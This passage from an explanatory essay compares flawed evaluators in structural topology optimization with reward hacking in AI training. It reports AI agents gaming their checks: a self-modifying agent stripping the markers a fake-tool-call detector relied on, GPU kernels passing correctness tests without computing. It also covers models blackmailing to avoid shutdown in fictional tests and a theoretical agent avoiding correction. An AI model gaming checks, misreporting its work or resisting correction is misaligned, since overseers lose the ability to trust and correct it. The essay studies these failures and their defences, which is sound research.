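After $d$ hours on the design, one more hour adds about $5/\sqrt d$ points, or 0.5 by the hundredth hour. If $b$ is below 0.5, spending all the time on the design gives the highest score.

| Points per hour from easing the test | Hours on the design | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 83 | 102 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
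| 2 | 6 | 25 | 213 |

At 0.6 points per hour, an agent would make the test easier only if it had more than 69 hours, and it would spend every hour beyond 69 doing so. A short trial could therefore miss the problem.

Many tests fail all at once, after a single edit. If the edit takes $c$ of the 100 hours and adds $G$ points, it pays when

$$G>10\left(\sqrt{100}-\sqrt{100-c}\right).$$

A one-hour edit has to add only about half a point, while a 36-hour edit has to add more than 20. Better security raises $c$, but a large enough $G$ still makes the edit worthwhile.

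*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen measure from interfering with the measurement itself. A better specification can fix the first problem, but preventing the second requires a system in which agents cannot control their own reward. Real cases don't always fit clearly into one category.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

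The system starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model a command line and a file editor. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agents cannot change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive.

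After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added useful features, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and making several attempts before choosing one. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which had played no part in its selection, and a trick that worked only on SWE-bench's tests would not have transferred like this.

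In another experiment that went wrong, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the language model from making false reports. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever a tool really ran, so any markers in the model's own text counted as an imitated tool call. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 2.

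Agent 96 scored 1.67 with genuine countermeasures. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. Its code used a different format and no longer recorded the markers, although the instructions had said to leave them alone. Without the markers, the check had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing tool calls. A comment in the code describes the edit as a change of format, so we can't tell whether the model meant to defeat the check, but selection by score would favour the edit either way.

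Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see that code. Even with the code hidden, however, the check still relied on markers that the agent's own code produced.

### Kernels that only appeared to be fast

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that automatically writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, using Nvidia's CUDA platform. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translates operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels and then searches for faster versions. Language models propose kernels, and a program compares their output with PyTorch's and times them. The correct ones serve as examples for the next proposals.

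On 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, the system's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's version, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was 50 times or more.

Some of these results were false. Sakana AI added a statement to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* acknowledging that a flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologized and said it had made the test program more robust.

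*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes one way a kernel can pass a correctness check without calculating anything. The test program read the kernel's output from the same region of memory as the reference answer. A kernel that did nothing left the correct answer in place, so it passed in almost no time. The kernel had not edited the test, but because it shared memory with the test, the result no longer depended on the kernel's work.

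Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such faults inflated the measured speed-ups. The researchers ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

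One loophole came from an omission in the task specification, not from the test program. This type of task asked for the average of a set of numbers that always add up to one. The answer depends only on how many numbers there are, so a kernel can return it without reading the input. Separating the kernel from the test would not fix this.

Lange and colleagues built a new test program that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. Language-model checkers screen the kernels first, but they judged correctness with only 73 to 82% accuracy, so the hardware tests are still needed. The Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired faulty tasks, added more varied random inputs, and lengthened very short tasks so start-up time would no longer dominate the measurement.

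The lab also recommends comparing every reported time with a physical limit. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about $2\times4096^3\approx137$ billion operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so the calculation needs at least

$$\frac{1.37\times10^{11}}{9.9\times10^{14}}\approx0.00014\text{ seconds}.$$

A time below the limit means that something is wrong, whatever the test program reports, but a false time above it would still get through. The lab warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, and it advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels by hand. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison with Sakana's archive that began by rejecting any kernel a reviewing program classed as gaming.

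### The theory of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways that an agent choosing actions to maximize a reward can tamper with it. The agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that calculates the reward, or with the function's input, which is the information it receives about the world. Agent 114 resembles the second case because it left the checking code alone and changed the information that code received.

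Their main example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t D_t+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t K_t,$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ count the diamonds and rocks in the area. The intended values of $\theta$ are $1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The program starts with the wrong values, and a user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch either value by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the area, it receives 2, while the intended reward is 0.

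One remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. The agent judges all future outcomes by the reward function it has now, at time $k$:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world. Making tomorrow's test easier then earns nothing by today's test. In the 100-hour illustration, this sets $b$ to zero.

As a side effect, the agent may resist correction. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider another agent, which plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. That agent does not avoid the user or change the values itself, and it collects diamonds as intended.

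Another remedy is to have the agent treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that it cannot influence. The agent then has reason to accept reliable corrections, but it may ignore a valid one if its model of how people give corrections is poor. It may also seek information in unacceptable ways, such as forcefully questioning the user.

One proposal for addressing input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera still has the information that they are pictures. The proposal works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

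These results depend on assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also concern what an agent has reason to do when it plans ahead. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection can preserve helpful changes that no agent planned, so the procedure that compares agents would need protection too. The remedies also don't fix a badly chosen reward function.

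### Separating the agent from its score

The simplest defence is to keep the evaluator where the agent cannot reach it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. In its system, one agent rewrites another's code. The rewritten agent then works on AI research tasks using visible scores. A program grades that agent's final answers on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if the average hidden grade improves.

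In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on kernel tasks that had not been used in the selection. They put each kernel into a real training program to see whether its speed-up survived. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing had directly rewarded honesty. The size of this drop is uncertain because it was from about 21 of 38 cases to 12 of 38, in a single run.

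One of the accepted changes shows that the separation was incomplete. A hidden scoring script crashed on all of a task's test cases if any one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably also raised the agent's score, and the same access might have allowed a harmful change.

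Hidden tests also don't stop an agent from exploiting the visible ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that 73.8% of kernel optimizations and 46.8% of algorithm optimizations improved the visible score without improving results on hidden tasks. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting, because they count any gain that didn't carry over to the hidden tasks. Prompting agents to criticize their own work reduced the kernel figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but didn't consistently help on the algorithm tasks.

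Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, deliberately let the evaluator change. A learned code reviewer helps to score coding agents and stays fixed for a set period. A new reviewer can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then discards the scores that depended on the old one. If each reviewer's measured accuracy $\hat Q$ is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$ on those examples, then

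$$Q_{\text{new}}\ge\hat Q_{\text{new}}-\eta\ge\hat Q_{\text{old}}-\eta\ge Q_{\text{old}}-2\eta .$$

With an error of 2 percentage points, a replacement reviewer can be at most 4 points worse on the fixed examples, but it could still become worse at judging unfamiliar code. The best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator was fixed.

More capable agents have more ways to cross the boundary. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) argues that they also exploit rewards in more sophisticated ways. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents went far beyond the security test they had been given, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored. Everitt and colleagues try to remove the incentive to tamper because they do not expect isolation or encryption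 to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

Some systems rely on instructions alone. The prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. Agent 114 broke a similar instruction, so such an instruction also needs a technical barrier.

If a topology optimizer can output only densities, keeping the evaluator separate from it is enough to prevent tampering, though the evaluator's existing errors remain. For an agent that runs code, the boundary must also cover shared memory, scoring scripts and any records the evaluator reads. If a program outside agent 114's control had recorded the tool calls, the agent would not have earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

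## Which engineering practices carry over to training AI systems

Structural engineers have long dealt with evaluators that are wrong without any tampering, and several of their practices have counterparts in AI training. These help, but usually less than the original practices do in engineering.

### Treating the cause instead of the symptom

Blurring a checkerboard pattern out of a finished design doesn't correct the error that produced it, because the simulation still overestimates the pattern's stiffness. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar risk of removing a behavior without fixing its cause when their Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

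In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first tried to reduce this misbehaviour directly, by training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

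Training a model on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

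Some part of the training might have rewarded the misbehaviour, or the safety training might have had a gap that let the model fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The evidence favoured a gap. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests gave the model tools and a goal to pursue. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

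This diagnosis led to a remedy quite unlike the test. In the new training conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on them matched the best results of the direct method with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the score on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

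This diagnosis is still weaker than the one for checkerboards. Díaz and Sigmund could calculate the false stiffness from the equations of the four-node cell, whereas Kutasov and colleagues inferred the cause from which changes in training helped, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their findings. The same examples can also teach different values, as *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed by giving identical alignment training to two models that had first studied different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

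### Staying close to a trusted model

Filters prevent many degenerate structures by excluding fine detail from the search. The usual restriction in chatbot training is a penalty for moving away from a base model that already writes sensible text. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score highly on it. With $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the chatbot gives response $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ for the base model's probability and $U$ for the predicted reward, the problem is

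$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} .$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bohlinger and Peters' penalty on unfamiliar robot bodies served the same purpose.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. A small change in behaviour can then exploit a very large error.

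Suppose the base model's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. Almost all rewards then lie between 1 and 3, and rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. Suppose also that these extreme rewards are errors. A chatbot that produces such a response once in a thousand times raises its average reward from 1.5 to about 16.5. The KL divergence is only

$$0.001\,\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log 0.999\approx0.02 .$$

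The other 999 responses are no better than before. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150, so the penalty would discourage it far more strongly.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can raise the expected quality of the best policy as high as one likes, provided the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Their results from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated and found little to exploit. Using the best such text 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

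The independence condition is harder to satisfy. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training works as well as it does.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different measure of distance. Its starting point is that a proxy, the reward used in training, usually tracks the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys while people drive normally. An optimizer raised average speed by stopping cars on the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely, but the stopped cars then had extremely long journeys.

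If the proxy $\tilde R$ and true reward $R$ have correlation $r$ under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$J$ is the average reward, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ averages the ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts 1, so it grows very quickly when a policy does things the base policy almost never did. In the extreme-rewards example, $\chi^2$ is about a million, while the KL divergence is 0.02. With $r=0.8$, the bound would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy had risen by more than 600 standard deviations, but it rose by about 17.

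They also measure a policy's distance from the base policy over the situations it reaches as well as its choices in each one. A policy that gives a simulated diabetic slightly too little insulin at every step differs little from the base policy at any single step, but over time it moves the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward each method achieved, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

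| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, new penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy became much worse than the one it started from. The new penalty did best in all four columns, but each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. Calculating the strength from the theory requires the correlation $r$, which also depends on the true reward.

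Restriction also limits improvement here, as it does with filters. In the glucose simulator, training with the new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only about 11%, because good policies were too far from the base policy.

Caution early in training may also make reward exploitation worse later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data later exploited their reward models more, once training used their own new responses. In its analysis, the damage grows more than proportionally with the conservatism, so the penalty has a best strength, and raising it past that point is not safer.

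### Evaluators that share their mistakes

The robust formulation scores a mechanism by its worst-performing altered version. The nearest common practice in AI is to score each response with several reward models or language-model judges, then take the average or the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

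A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Adding judges to a panel cannot raise $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of independent judges the panel is worth, above $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared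 with 71.8% for its best member.

More capable judges do not necessarily solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. The ten open-weight judges in the table are five models, each used with two prompt styles.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority correct |
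|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they share a larger fraction of their errors than the open-weight models do. Their panel is still the most accurate because they make far fewer errors. However, the few errors that all three share are the most useful to an optimizer that searches for mistakes.

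Could the judges' disagreements reveal these mistakes? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that they cannot. Let judge $j$ score a response as its true quality plus an error, $r_j=q+e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies between responses,

$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

If every judge overrates confident language by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if confident language really were better. No way of combining the scores can distinguish the two cases without outside evidence or further assumptions. Even taking the lowest score does not help, because it contains the shared error.

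The experiment is consistent with this, although it was a weak test. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a program chose one answer per problem. The chosen answer was correct for 10.8% of problems when the program ranked answers by the lowest of their five scores, 10.0% when it used the average, and 7.5% when it used only the best single model. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems, so the comparison could not distinguish the lowest score from the average.

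The robust formulation has an advantage over these ensembles because an engineer knows which manufacturing errors to expect and can test versions of a design with those errors. Reward models differ only because of accidents in their data and training, so nothing ensures that one of them will give a low score to a response that the others overrate.

Theory supports averaging reward models under suitable conditions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a chatbot's gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and derives how quickly an average of reward models gets closer to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to the engineering method. It builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework and optimizes for the worst true reward allowed by an assumed correlation between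 the proxy and the true reward. This method doesn't depend on which reward models are available, but the developer still has to know the correlation.

### Re-checking against known answers

Finer meshes approach the exact solution of the equations, but nothing guarantees that larger reward models, their obvious counterpart in AI training, approach what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward in their chatbot experiment. They did not train a chatbot directly on it because they had found that enough optimization exploited the larger model too.

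Known answers are a better reference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school math problems without seeing the correct answers. The same model served as the evaluator, and the reward was the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented it, and showing the answers to 10% kept accuracy stable.

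This remedy requires reliably correct answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two independent reward models as references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that scored higher on one model tended to score lower on the other. A developer who re-checks a chatbot's advice with one model might therefore approve advice that would score poorly on the other.

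Even where correct answers exist, a formal guarantee can require a great deal of data. Afrin and Shihab compared an ensemble's scores with two references to derive a limit on how much a search could exploit the ensemble's errors. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

A re-check also stops being independent once it guides the search. This does no harm when engineers refine the mesh during optimization, because the finer model is still closer to the physics. But a held-out test of AI behaviour loses its value if developers train on cases like it, as happened with the blackmail tests.

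### Keeping a person in the loop

Some defects are easier to recognize than to specify. Chandler's *Integrating humans with AI in structural design* describes a method by Dat Ha and Josephine Carstensen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that relies on engineers to spot them. The program pauses partway through a design and shows it to an engineer, who can mark a region and ask for thicker or thinner members there. In one beam, Ha and Carstensen marked a strut that looked likely to fail early. The program removed it and strengthened others to compensate.

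The method uses an engineer's judgment in place of part of the full physics calculation, so it takes about 10 minutes instead of hours. Carstensen says the results are not quite as good as the slower method's but much better than the automatic design they started from.

As with engineering optimizers, people can intervene in AI training by inspecting behaviour and changing the reward. But flaws are harder to spot in a chatbot than in a beam, which an engineer can see whole in one picture, knowing what a weak strut looks like. Nobody can view all of a chatbot's possible responses at once, and harm to its users may take months to appear.

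### What happens to goals left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such intervention is necessary. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but gives the optimizer an objective that includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it always frees some resources for the features in the objective.

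Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value $U$ is the sum of the four. The limits on users' attention require

$$s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2\le100 .$$

Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and both start at 2. The other two can then start at about 6.8. If the optimizer raises revenue and engagement together, the outcomes are:

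| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well at first because revenue and engagement are too low. After the second row, each gain in score lowers the total value. The last step raises the score by only 0.14 and lowers the total value by almost 2.

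Driving an omitted feature to its minimum does not always cause serious harm. A bracket without a brace against sideways knocks may be adequate indoors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm can exceed any given amount if two conditions hold: any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The second condition explains why many engineering omissions have limited consequences, since an optimizer can remove only the material that is there.

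The paper describes two remedies. The first forbids any change to the omitted features, which is hard to enforce if nobody can list them. In the second, a person regularly updates the objective to include whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, that is revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, when the person should stop. The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the optimizer never lowers a feature without gaining anything in return, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the optimizer may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

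An objective can also fail when it rewards the right things by slightly wrong amounts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that should reach a goal worth $M$ but also receives $M/20$ for each step it stands at a useful stepping stone. If the agent spends about 1,000 steps in an unrewarded state after each visit to the goal, reaching the goal earns an average of about $M/1000$ per step. Standing still at the stepping stone earns $M/20$ per step, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

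### Patches and their neighbours

If an engineer or AI developer forbids each bad result as it appears, the search may move to a similar one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy", and *Nearest unblocked strategy* is also the title of an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. In the article's example, an AI meant to make people happy plans to give them heroin. Each time the programmers penalize its plan, the AI switches to the nearest one that the penalties don't cover, first cocaine, then an unlisted drug, then paying other people to administer heroin.

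Topology optimization developed in much the same way. Filters left grey edges, projections sharpened the edges but left narrow hinges, and the first robust formulation penalized the hinges but allowed superfluous patches of material. The sequence still ended in methods that produce usable parts.

The lasting repairs worked partly because they applied to every design, whereas Yin and Ananthasuresh's unsuccessful limit on cells at corner contacts targeted a known bad shape. A minimum width, or a test on a thinner version of the design, also covers shapes that nobody has thought of. The Arbital article similarly recommends confining an AI system to approved kinds of strategy instead of excluding known bad ones from an unlimited range.

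Engineers also worked under conditions that the article treats as exceptions. It argues that the problem recurs when a search covers a domain too rich to describe fully and its designers cannot state exactly what they value. A chess program avoids this problem because the rules define a win. Topology optimization searches a huge range of designs, but its governing equations let engineers measure how well each repair worked. The physics also stayed the same between repairs, whereas the AI in the example keeps becoming more capable and finding new options.

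The engineering practices should carry over best to the parts of AI training that have a firm reference, such as mathematics problems with known answers. They should carry over less well to human intent, for which there is no equation to solve more accurately.

A commenter on the article objects that maximizing an explicit goal with hand-added exceptions is plainly unworkable, so sensible developers will choose another design. Kutasov and colleagues' results give some support to each side. Their first remedy was a patch of this kind, and it left misbehaviour elsewhere. Their later training reduced misbehaviour in situations quite unlike the examples, which suggests that examples can teach a model more than which particular actions to avoid.

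### When the optimizer learns from the loophole

When a topology optimizer produces a checkerboard, the engineer adds a filter and restarts from uniform grey. The mistake has no further effect, because the run did not change the optimizer. Training, however, modifies the AI model itself, so exploiting a loophole in one task may affect how the model behaves on others.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's coding exercises also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In some runs, the instructions described three ways to cheat and forbade their use. In others, the model had already been trained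 on invented articles about the same tricks.

With the instructions, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. With the articles alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Cheating spread to other misbehaviour much less consistently. After studying the articles and learning to cheat, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. Its rates on the other tests that Golechha and colleagues list separately were 10% or less.

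Some of the increase may not come from cheating. Two of the four models became more misaligned from studying the articles, before any coding exercises. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a control run where cheating was impossible. When Golechha and colleagues combined the articles with the instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model scored better on the misalignment tests than before. Cheating can therefore spread to other behaviour but doesn't always, and they have not established what determines whether it does.

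The distance penalty gave little protection in these experiments, and most of the penalty strengths tested still allowed cheating. In a comparison of two runs of the larger Olmo model, one with the penalty and one without, the penalized model more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. Someone who checked only its written reasoning could have missed the cheating.

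An engineer can use an optimizer to find flaws in a specification, then fix them one at a time. But a developer who fixes a flawed coding exercise partway through training still has a model whose training rewarded the exploit. The developer may need to return to a version saved before the model learned to cheat, and to test the repaired model on tasks unrelated to code.
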